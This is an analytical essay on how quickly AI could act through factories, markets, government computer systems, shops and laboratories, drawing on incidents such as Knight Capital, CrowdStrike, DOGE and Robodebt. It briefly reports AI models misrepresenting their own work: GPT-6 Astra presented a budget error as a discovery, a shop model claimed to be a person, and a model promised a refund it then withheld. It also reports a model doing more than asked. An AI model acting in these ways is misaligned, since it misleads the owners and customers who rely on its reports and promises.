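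AI could also help with rare failures. If a robot does its job correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and repeats it 10,000 times a day, it fails about ten times a day, which is frequent enough for the owner to keep a person nearby. An AI that noticed a dropped part and had the arm pick it up would remove the need for that person. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that software holds robots back more than hardware is therefore quite strong for factory arms. It gives less support to a forecast of days or months, because somebody would have to equip and test the arms one workplace at a time.

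### What people do in heavy industry

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much of the work in heavy industry requires a physical body. The estimate starts from the automated economy in Binder's growth calculation, which is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. Binder used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, to break the occupations in those industries into activities. Binder then weighted each activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities into five groups according to what automating them would take.

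In the table below, the last three rows divide up the fifth group, manual work, which makes up 33 per cent of the total.

| What the task requires | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the economy would not need it, or only a remote worker | Over half |
| Operating a machine, such as a crane | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or reading an instrument | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% |
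| Manual work outdoors, such as construction | About 11% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | About 6% |

The remote tasks are mostly paperwork, routine data collection and coordination. For machine operation, Binder suggests adding sensors to the vehicle or crane and letting AI send the control signals. Companies already do this under limited conditions. Komatsu and Caterpillar sell driverless trucks for mines, and Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Waymo expands slowly because it has to map each new city and adapt its software, but a more capable AI might not need those steps. Fixed sensors could do much of the inspection and measurement, and a small drone or walking robot could take the readings that workers now walk around to collect.

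Suppose AI took over everything except the manual third of the work, and the same workforce spent all its time on that third. By Amdahl's law, the workforce could then support about three times as much output (1 / 0.33) without new robots, which is not far from the fourfold ceiling in Davidson's growth model. However, this would require enough machines, materials and power for three times the production, and most plants do not have that much to spare.

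Manual work in factories is the easiest of the three kinds to automate, because owners can rearrange the building around the machines. But workers still assemble nearly all wire harnesses, the bundles of cable in cars and other machines, by hand, because cables bend unpredictably and the designs vary. Repair is even harder to automate. Binder guesses that anyone who had to automate everything today would fail on a few per cent of tasks, mainly work done by feel in places the worker cannot see.

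*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) gives a similar ranking. It scores 19,000 O*NET tasks on features such as how much unwritten know-how they need and how much data exists about them. Maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed to automation, and management and science were among the most. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but they are not independent, because both use the same database and depend on judgements about what makes a task hard for machines.

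Many of the database's entries are hard to classify because they combine several actions. "Inspect and repair a pump", for example, would involve looking, thinking and using a wrench. Putting it among the manual tasks would hide some desk work, while splitting it would ignore that the same person does both parts in one visit.

Shares of labour also differ from shares of lead time. Repair is only about 6 per cent of the work, yet a broken pump can stop a whole refinery until a mechanic arrives. Binder counts a task as remote if a person could do it from a desk with the right information, but in an older plant that information may be on a dial that isn't connected to anything. Binder's breakdown of tasks is good evidence that heavy industry contains a great deal of work for AI without hands, but not of how much of that work AI could start next month. Binder also accepts that the factories and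 machines for full automation do not yet exist.

### How fast commands spread and how slowly people repair the damage

Accidents give the best measurements of how quickly software can act through existing systems, because investigators reconstruct them to the minute. None of the accidents described below involved advanced AI.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the timeline from the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Other traders' programs bought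 the contracts and sold them on, which raised the volume, and a program that followed volume would then sell faster.

The price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of 1,100 contracts at the end of that fall pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. That triggered an automatic five-second pause. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

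The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had been. Prices were mostly back to normal by 3:08 p.m., but the full findings on what had happened didn't come out until 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

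Regulators have since added more automatic limits on trading. If a share's price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). These limits would also apply to any AI that trades. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) argued that controls that relied on human judgement and speed needed rethinking for automated markets.

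Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 shows what can happen when a firm relies on people to notice and intervene. According to the SEC order, a technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market missed one. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the yes-or-no marker that had once switched that function on, so when marked orders arrived that morning, the eighth server ran the old function.

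The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. An earlier change to the code had disconnected the counter that would have stopped it, so it kept buying and selling. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

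Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, senior employees could see the positions growing on a screen but could not use it to stop the orders. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run the old function too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

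An AI reading those emails might well have prevented the loss, so the case partly supports automation. It also shows how much damage a program can do with ordinary, authorised access before people can diagnose the problem. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not linked it to anything that could block an order.

Returning a payment can be as easy as sending it if the recipient agrees, but machines can be harder to restore. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the faulty file through, and Windows crashed when the security software on each computer read it.

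More than eight million devices went down, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The file spread so widely because CrowdStrike sent this kind of update without a gradual rollout, to protect customers quickly against new threats. It released larger software changes in stages and let customers stay a version behind. After the failure, CrowdStrike promised to stage the quick updates as well.

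Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. A computer that kept crashing as it started often could not stay connected long enough to receive the correction, so a person had to start it in a special mode and delete the file. Many customers brought machines back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of installations of the affected kind were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

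After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, its chief executive said in OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). The outage also disrupted the system that matches pilots and flight attendants with flights, on the busiest travel weekend of the summer. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. In an SEC filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the airline estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in extra expenses, but saved $50 million on fuel.

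An AI could not have sent commands to computers that would not start. It could have talked untrained staff through the repair by phone, much as Forethought imagines for factory work. Where there were enough staff, the last machines might have been working again days earlier.

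## How quickly governments can act through their computer systems

Much of what governments do ends in a record or a payment, so they have less to reboot or repair than airlines do. A tax office could in principle act about as fast as a payment network, but in the spring of 2020 American agencies acted both very quickly and very slowly under the same law.

### Relief payments and unemployment benefits in 2020

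On 27 March 2020 the United States enacted the CARES Act, a pandemic rescue law that required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to pay most adults $1,200, plus $500 for each child. The IRS issued 81.4 million payments worth $147.6 billion on 10 April, 14 days later, according to *Systems Processing Economic Impact Payments Performed Well* (2020), an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency. The IRS was closing more than 90 per cent of its offices at the time. Similar payments in 2008 had taken about 11 weeks to start.

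The IRS used 16 computer systems to make the payments. Programmers wrote code to find who was eligible, work out each amount and enter it in the person's tax account. A fault in that code disrupted the Individual Master File, the system that holds those accounts, for about 24 hours. The delayed payments went out the next business day. By 25 September the IRS had made more than 165 million payments worth $276 billion.

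The same law created three unemployment programmes for the states to run. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) compares how long states took to make their first payments.

| Programme | Who qualified | Days from the law to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| IRS relief payments | Most people below an income limit | 14 |
| $600 weekly supplement | Anyone receiving unemployment benefits | 25 on average |
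| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Self-employed people and others outside the normal system | 38 on average |
| Up to 13 extra weeks of benefits | People who had used up their normal benefits | 50 on average |

The state figures measure only how long each state took to pay its first claimant, and most people waited longer. The inspector general looked closely at twelve states. Nine had usable data on Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and none of the nine met the usual federal standard of paying 87 per cent of claimants within 21 days.

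The IRS was faster partly because it already had the records. According to the Tax Policy Center's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*, the first people paid had a recent tax return on file and had received their last refund by direct deposit. The IRS also got bank details from the agencies that pay pensions and veterans' benefits. The states had to collect new information, particularly from self-employed people, whose earnings don't appear in the wage reports that employers file.

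The IRS also had a simpler rule to apply, because it could calculate a relief payment from the income and family size on a tax return. An unemployment claim depends on why somebody stopped working and what they have earned since, so the amount owed can change every week. Of the three state programmes, the flat $600 supplement started first.

The IRS also had clearer legal authority. Within two days, most states had signed agreements to join the programmes, but state officials then had to build them while the Labor Department was still explaining the rules. They complained that its guidance came late and sometimes reopened questions they had thought settled. The IRS had a smaller problem of this kind. Good Morning America reported that by 30 April it had sent 1.1 million payments, worth $1.4 billion, to dead people. An auditor told Federal News Network that the IRS at first replied that the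 law didn't forbid such payments, then reversed its position and stopped them.

The states also had a harder job, because new claims rose to ten times their normal level within three weeks and each person needed a payment every week. The average unemployment insurance staff in the twelve states grew from 816 people to almost 3,000 by the end of July, and about half of those 3,000 were contractors. Thousands of copies of an AI that could read claims and answer telephones would have helped a great deal with this work.

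Better software alone would have helped less. States that had finished modernising their systems started Pandemic Unemployment Assistance 8 days sooner than states still planning to modernise, and the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner, but they started the $600 supplement no sooner. Old computers therefore don't account for most of the wait, although modern systems in 2020 were far less capable than today's AI.

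The delay did not make the payments more accurate. TIGTA found that the IRS had calculated about 98 per cent of its first 157 million payments correctly. Two fifths of the states skipped some of the record checks the Labor Department required. The department's inspector general assumed the programme's usual error rate of 10 per cent and estimated that at least $39.2 billion of unemployment payments were improper. Later federal estimates of fraud alone exceeded $100 billion.

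The IRS was slow to pay people it had little information about. By late May, four in ten working-age adults in poverty had not reported receiving a payment, according to the Tax Policy Center. The Financial Health Network (2021) found that one in 20 eligible people were still waiting after six months. Law360 reported that more than a million people on federal benefits had not received their payments, including 585,329 whose bank account details the IRS had. The IRS still had to determine whether some of them qualified.

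### Changing systems that are sixty years old

The Individual Master File, which handled those 81 million payments, is about 60 years old. Old systems can be very fast at jobs they are already programmed to do, but changing them safely is much slower.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to replace. They named 69, and GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies the 11 in the worst condition, all between 23 and 60 years old. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. Two belong to the Treasury and run partly on COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that fewer and fewer programmers know. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

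In 2019 GAO named ten systems in urgent need of replacement, and by February 2025 agencies had finished replacing three of them. By then the IRS had spent well over a decade trying to replace the Individual Master File, and GAO's *Information Technology* audit found that the agency had suspended two projects essential to replacing it.

AI is now very good at programming, so it could probably make rewriting old government software much faster. It could read millions of lines of COBOL, describe what they do and write a modern version with tests. But somebody would still have to decide which of a program's oddities carry out the law and which are old mistakes. The new system would also have to run alongside the old one for a while, because an error could stop somebody's pension.

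Replacing a government computer system can fail for reasons other than code. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its medical records between 2001 and 2017 because of poor planning, high costs and delays. For its fourth attempt, it bought a commercial system and installed it at five medical centres, but paused further installations in 2023 because clinicians and patients found that the system did not meet their needs. It resumed planning for more sites in late 2024. An AI might have found some of those faults in simulated appointments, but clinicians would still have had to learn the system while treating patients.

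Nobody has a full list of the government's old computer systems. CGI, a technology contractor, describes a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026 that would require agencies to compile one and write five-year plans to replace those systems. Five years may be reasonable for agencies that work as they do now, but it would seem very long to anyone who expects AGI sooner.

Even a system that works well needs people to update it, since tax law changes every year. The IRS lost many staff before the 2026 tax season, and the team that processes returns was 18 per cent smaller than the year before, according to FedScoop. The IRS told auditors that staff losses had delayed updates to some of its processing systems. GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) puts the average time to process a personal return on paper at about a month, twice as long as in 2025. Automation answered 41 per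 cent of telephone calls, up from 34 per cent, but the average wait for a call still rose from three minutes to eight.

### What Estonia automated

Estonia started linking its government databases in 2001. Each agency keeps its own records, and other agencies can request particular items through X-Road, a shared exchange that secures the connection and logs each request. Residents use a digital identity to log in and sign documents. The law generally stops agencies from building a second database to collect information the state already has.

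This gives the whole government an advantage like the one the IRS had in 2020. Most Estonians receive a pre-filled tax return that they only have to check and confirm. When parents register a birth, the system determines which family benefits they qualify for and offers them without an application.

Officials still handle cases that the records don't settle. Social workers assess how much care a disabled person needs, and tax inspectors question returns that look wrong. A registrar normally reviews an application to form a company, even if the founders complete it in minutes. Couples have been able to apply for a divorce online since late 2024, but they have to wait at least a month before an official finalizes the divorce.

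Estonia is good evidence that a government can automate routine decisions without advanced AI, but weaker evidence that a large country could do so quickly. Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people, built its system over two decades and had few old computers to replace after it left the Soviet Union. Much of the work was passing laws about who may see which data. An AI could draft such laws and connect the databases, but the United States would still have to decide whether the 50 states and the federal government should share their data.

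Systems that share a component can also fail at the same time. In 2017 researchers found a security flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The government suspended the affected certificates that November, and cardholders had to update them online or in person before using them again.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

In 2025 the United States ran something close to an experiment in acting through central systems without rebuilding them first. An executive order of 20 January created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), initially led by Elon Musk, and required agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and software. Its staff were mostly newcomers to government with strong technical skills and the president's support. They had the kind of permission that an AI acting for the government would need.

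At the Treasury, DOGE staff went to the bureau that makes payments for most federal agencies. An agency approves and certifies a list of payments, the bureau turns the list into payment files, and the Federal Reserve sends the money. Anyone who controls the bureau's step could in principle stop a payment by any of those agencies. One DOGE project was to flag foreign-aid payments for the State Department to review.

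According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three payment systems in January and February 2025. The bureau also mistakenly gave this person the power to change and delete data in one of the systems, but the auditors found no sign that the employee had changed anything. The employee sent unencrypted payment information to another agency, which may have exposed the personal details of more than 350 people, according to the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026). A second employee had no login but could ask staff to bring up any payment data on their screens, and the bureau kept no list of what this person saw.

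DOGE had far more effect through orders to end contracts and grants than through the payment systems. By 10 March, the secretary of state said, the government had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, its foreign-aid agency. By April, DOGE had listed 65 per cent of the contract terminations and 92 per cent of the grant terminations that would eventually appear on its public "Wall of Receipts", according to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

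Ending contracts and leases was quick because it takes little more than a written notice. Settling the consequences takes longer. A contractor normally has a year to submit its costs after the government ends a contract, and an agency that leaves a rented building has to find another and move. On 30 March 2025 DOGE listed 679 office leases as terminated. It later removed 415 of them because the government was no longer considering ending them. Of the remaining 264, 108 were already being ended before DOGE existed.

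Courts intervened within weeks, with mixed results. On 8 February a federal judge temporarily barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems, and in April another judge allowed one trained employee back in. In March the Supreme Court left in place an order to pay about $2 billion to aid groups for completed work. That month a judge also ruled that DOGE's part in dismantling USAID was probably unconstitutional, but an appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later, and the agency closed in July. Another judge blocked DOGE's access to Social Security records, but the Supreme Court restored it in June. It was harder for a court to bring back an aid programme after the clinics had shut and the staff had left than to order the government to pay a bill or close an account.

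By July 2026 DOGE was reporting savings of $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 per cent of the grant savings. Of the $61 billion DOGE claimed from contracts, $27.4 billion came from contracts that agencies had not terminated, though they had reduced the value of some. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a military health contract after agreeing to leave it alone. GAO examined 21 contracts closely and found that agencies had freed $77.8 million in committed funds, while DOGE had claimed savings of $4 billion from one of them.

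Some of the work that was cut continued under a new contract. The Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract for modernising financial systems, then gave the same company a new contract for $27.4 million to finish the job. White House spokesman Harrison Fields defended DOGE's totals as "rigorously scrubbed", according to The Jackpot's *Just how much has DOGE exaggerated its numbers*.

DOGE also used AI. ProPublica reported in 2025 that an engineer had asked a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The program gave the model only the beginning of each document, and the model sometimes misjudged a contract's value by a factor of a thousand. Today's models would make fewer such errors, but the model also had to judge whether a hospital needed a service, and the contract alone often doesn't contain that information. Much of DOGE's trouble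 arose because it could find and cancel contracts faster than it could learn what they were for.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake with a much simpler program. People on benefits there report their earnings every two weeks. The agency compared those reports with tax records, which give only a yearly total, to find people who seemed to have earned more than they declared. Staff had usually checked these cases by asking the employer for payslips. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, software instead divided the yearly total evenly and treated the result as the person's earnings for each two-week period.

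Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefits. The software would average the yearly income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, even though the person had correctly reported earning nothing. The person would then have to prove that the report was correct, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

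Removing the employer check raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The check would have caught the error. Altogether, the government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this would probably be unlawful without new legislation. The government automated the scheme in 2016 anyway and stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court. It promised refunds in May 2020. A royal commission reported in 2023, and in 2025, nine years after automating the scheme, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

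A capable AI would probably have noticed that averaging income makes no sense for people with irregular work, but the people running the scheme had already received that warning. Australia's mistaken demands for money also fell on the families least able to afford them, who bore the cost until they could prove the claim wrong. When the IRS wrongly paid dead people, the government bore the cost, which was about half a per cent of the money it had sent out by late May. Governments therefore have a much better case for letting software pay people automatically than for letting it collect debts or stop benefits.

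### AI agents in government

Governments announced many AI agents in 2025 and 2026, but most of those known to be working helped people prepare or find something and left the decision to an official.

In late 2025, the IRS began introducing Salesforce's Agentforce in three offices, including the one that handles appeals. The software could search for documents and summarise cases, but a Salesforce executive said it could not make final decisions or pay out money. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration made AI agents available to its staff, who could choose whether to use them for tasks such as managing meetings and helping with reviews.

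Ukraine went a little further in September 2025, when it opened a public test version of an assistant on its government services portal. People could ask it in a chat for an income certificate, and the assistant delivered the document itself, so this small service was automated end to end. The facts were already in a state database, and issuing the certificate required no judgement.

In the same month, Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said that it would take over decisions on public contracts. The version already in use was an assistant on the government's website that had helped people obtain about 36,600 documents. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to build and trial an assistant with the British government to guide people through public services, starting with job seekers.

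Agencies do not always know what AI tools they have deployed. *IRS AI Ambitions at Risk Amid Staffing Cuts and Lack of Strategy* summarises a March 2026 GAO audit, which found that the IRS's list of its AI uses was incomplete. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool was supposed to help, and the list left out several tools that investigators used to build criminal cases.

None of these systems gave an AI the kind of authority that DOGE's staff had, partly because early agents made too many mistakes. Even with better models, governments will keep some of this caution, because in many countries an official has to be able to explain a decision and answer for it in court.

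### Civil servants as a delay and as a check

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, treats slow government as a danger in itself. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, governments will have to decide about new weapons and other threats much faster than they do now, while elections and legislatures keep to fixed schedules. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper recommends removing the rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI before the pressure comes. The delays at state unemployment offices in 2020 support this. They protected nobody, and some families lost their homes or went without food while they waited.

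*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) argues that the same officials also protect people from their own government. A leader today has to act through thousands of employees, who can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. Soldiers will rarely fire on their own citizens. Some leaders never give an unlawful order because they expect somebody to report it. Software that does exactly what it is told would remove all of these obstacles. Fisher adds that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming that nobody could enforce them perfectly, so a government that noticed every small offence could choose which of its opponents to punish.

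The two arguments often concern the same step. When an Australian official phoned an employer for payslips, the call delayed the case and also protected the person from a false debt.

However, refusal did not work well in either recent case. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the Australian debts, warned the head of her department in 2017 that they were wrong, but the scheme ran for more than two years afterwards. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the US Treasury's most senior career official, resisted a request to halt foreign-aid payments. He reportedly argued that the Treasury had no legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified. His superiors put him on leave, and he retired within days. American law protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, but their superiors can still give the task to someone more willing.

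Although their objections failed to stop anything, Taylor's warnings became evidence for the royal commission, and Lebryk's dispute alerted the press and Congress about a week before the first court order. Fisher's argument is strongest for actions that need many people to cooperate, such as using an army against civilians, where replacing one objector would achieve little. It is weaker for a payment system that a handful of specialists can operate, because a determined government needs to replace only a few of them.

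Fisher proposes giving legislatures and courts their own AI, so that they can examine an automated government as fast as it acts. Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders. That might work better than relying on frightened employees, since every copy would refuse. But the copies would also share any mistake about the law, and whoever controlled the training could stop them all from refusing with a single update.

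## How well AI does when given real work, and who lets it act

Governments have mostly let AI prepare work for an official to approve. Some companies have gone further and let AI run a shop, design laboratory experiments or set the valves in a chemical plant.

### Work that an employer or client would accept

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results against a list of things they would expect a colleague's work to get right. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if its work satisfied the whole list. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 per cent.

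Epoch published another round in November, again with six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many standard tests. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

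In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count 65 per cent as a failure because a manager would have rejected every one of those results or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget for their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models. A person who knew the field would probably have caught the mistake, but only by reading the work closely.

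Adoption can therefore also jump after a long period of little change. A draft that needs checking and repair saves some time but still requires an employee. Once a model's work is good enough without repair, the employer can stop assigning the task to people. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

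*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It collects 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done for clients, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

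When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In the latest results, from July 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8 per cent, or about 38 of the 240 projects (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent, covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6 per cent (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026).

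A sixfold rise in nine months is very fast, and stronger models have come out since July. Part of the rise came from a better setup. The testers gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The real cost was lower because many projects stayed under the limit, but a client would also have had to pay someone to pick out the acceptable results.

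Checking AI work is hard to automate. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. It was far too generous to newer models, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators had accepted 6.3 per cent. It still ranked the models well, so it could help a developer choose between them, but a client couldn't rely on it to decide which work to accept.

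AI does much better on some other tests of office work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores about 75 per cent on tasks in banking, law and consulting that take professionals several hours. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, with little visible effect on the economy. Those tasks come with clear instructions and most of the necessary information. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that high scores on such tests would show that people could delegate more of their work, as programmers already do, but not that AI could take over whole professions.

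One of the most useful skills for acting through existing infrastructure is operating ordinary software through its screen, because old systems often have no other connection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, as 72.6 per cent, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. An owner could reasonably use such a system to update customer records, where somebody can correct an error the next day, but failing more than one task in four would be unacceptable for the controls of a water plant.

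None of these tests involves running something for months. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires physical labour, a long wait for results or dealing with other people, and a manager's job includes all three.

### Running a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, as the first stage of Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

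The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. The model found suppliers for unusual products with little trouble, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account. Around 1 April, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and red tie.

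Anthropic then switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and gave them better records of stock and customers. It also made the shop's AI look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and by December 2025 it rarely had a week in which it lost money. The AI still needed supervision. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

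Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar machine late in 2025 and tried much harder to take advantage of it. They persuaded the AI to make everything free and showed it forged documents from a supposed board of directors. It ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

These models are old by the standards of December 2026, so their losses are weak evidence of how much money a current model would make. The trials are better evidence of what caused the mistakes. Most of the mistakes involved other people, who bargained, flattered and lied, and a good part of Anthropic's improvement came from ordinary business procedures. More capable models can also behave badly in new ways. In results Andon Labs published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine, but it also told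 a customer that a refund was coming and then decided not to send it.

A model that is very good at hard problems may still misjudge what its owner wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often does more than the user asked for. This is one commentator's view, based largely on users' reports, but it matters for whether owners let an AI act, because an owner who gives an AI a limited job needs to know that it will stay within that job.

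### A laboratory where the model designs the experiments

Experiments suit AI better than shopkeeping in one respect, because instruments can measure the results and no customers are pressing for discounts. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported the results of experiments that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston.

The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The mixture includes cell extract, DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals, and small changes in the proportions can greatly change how much protein it makes. The team used a protein that glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness. Each round worked like this:

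1. GPT-5 received the goal, a list of available ingredients and the results so far, and proposed a large batch of mixtures.
2. A program checked every proposal and rejected any that the laboratory could not carry out, for instance because the volumes didn't fit.
3. Robots measured the liquids into plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells and moved the plates between machines.
4. The mixtures reacted at a controlled temperature, and an instrument measured the glow.
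5. The data went back to GPT-5, which analysed it, wrote down possible explanations and designed the next batch.

Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cost of the protein fell from $698 a gram, the best published result, to $422, a reduction of 40 per cent. The yield per litre rose by 27 per cent. From these two numbers one can work out how much of the saving came from cheaper ingredients:

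new cost per litre / old cost per litre = (422 / 698) × 1.27 = 0.77

The mixture itself therefore became about 23 per cent cheaper, and the higher yield accounts for the rest.

People prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and supervised the system. They had also chosen the problem, built the laboratory, and written the program that checked the proposals. GPT-5 took over the scientific desk work between rounds, which is a substantial part of a researcher's job.

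The result applies to one protein and one way of making it. It was compared with an earlier result from another laboratory, which doesn't show how well human scientists or a conventional optimisation program would have done with the same robots and 36,000 attempts. The result may therefore be partly due to the large number of tests.

GPT-5 beat the earlier record after three rounds, which took about two months, or nearly three weeks each. The reactions finish within a day. Much of the remaining time presumably went on preparing materials, processing about a hundred plates and fixing problems. A more intelligent model would shorten only some of that, and Ginkgo could shorten more of it by buying more machines. The case supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI can run many quick tests in parallel, but the AI used an existing laboratory, and few problems have one so suitable.

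### Cooling systems and a distillation column

AI has controlled industrial equipment directly for years, usually with specialised programs that learn to control one system by trial and error or from its past data. These programs are not language models and cannot do anything else.

The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment and cut the energy used for cooling by about 40 per cent in a test. Operators had to read each recommendation and apply it by hand, which they found too much trouble. By 2018 Google had let a new version apply the settings itself. Every five minutes the program read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different settings, discarded any that broke the safety limits and sent the best choice to the data centre. The local control system checked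 the command again before acting on it. The saving grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months as the program gathered more data.

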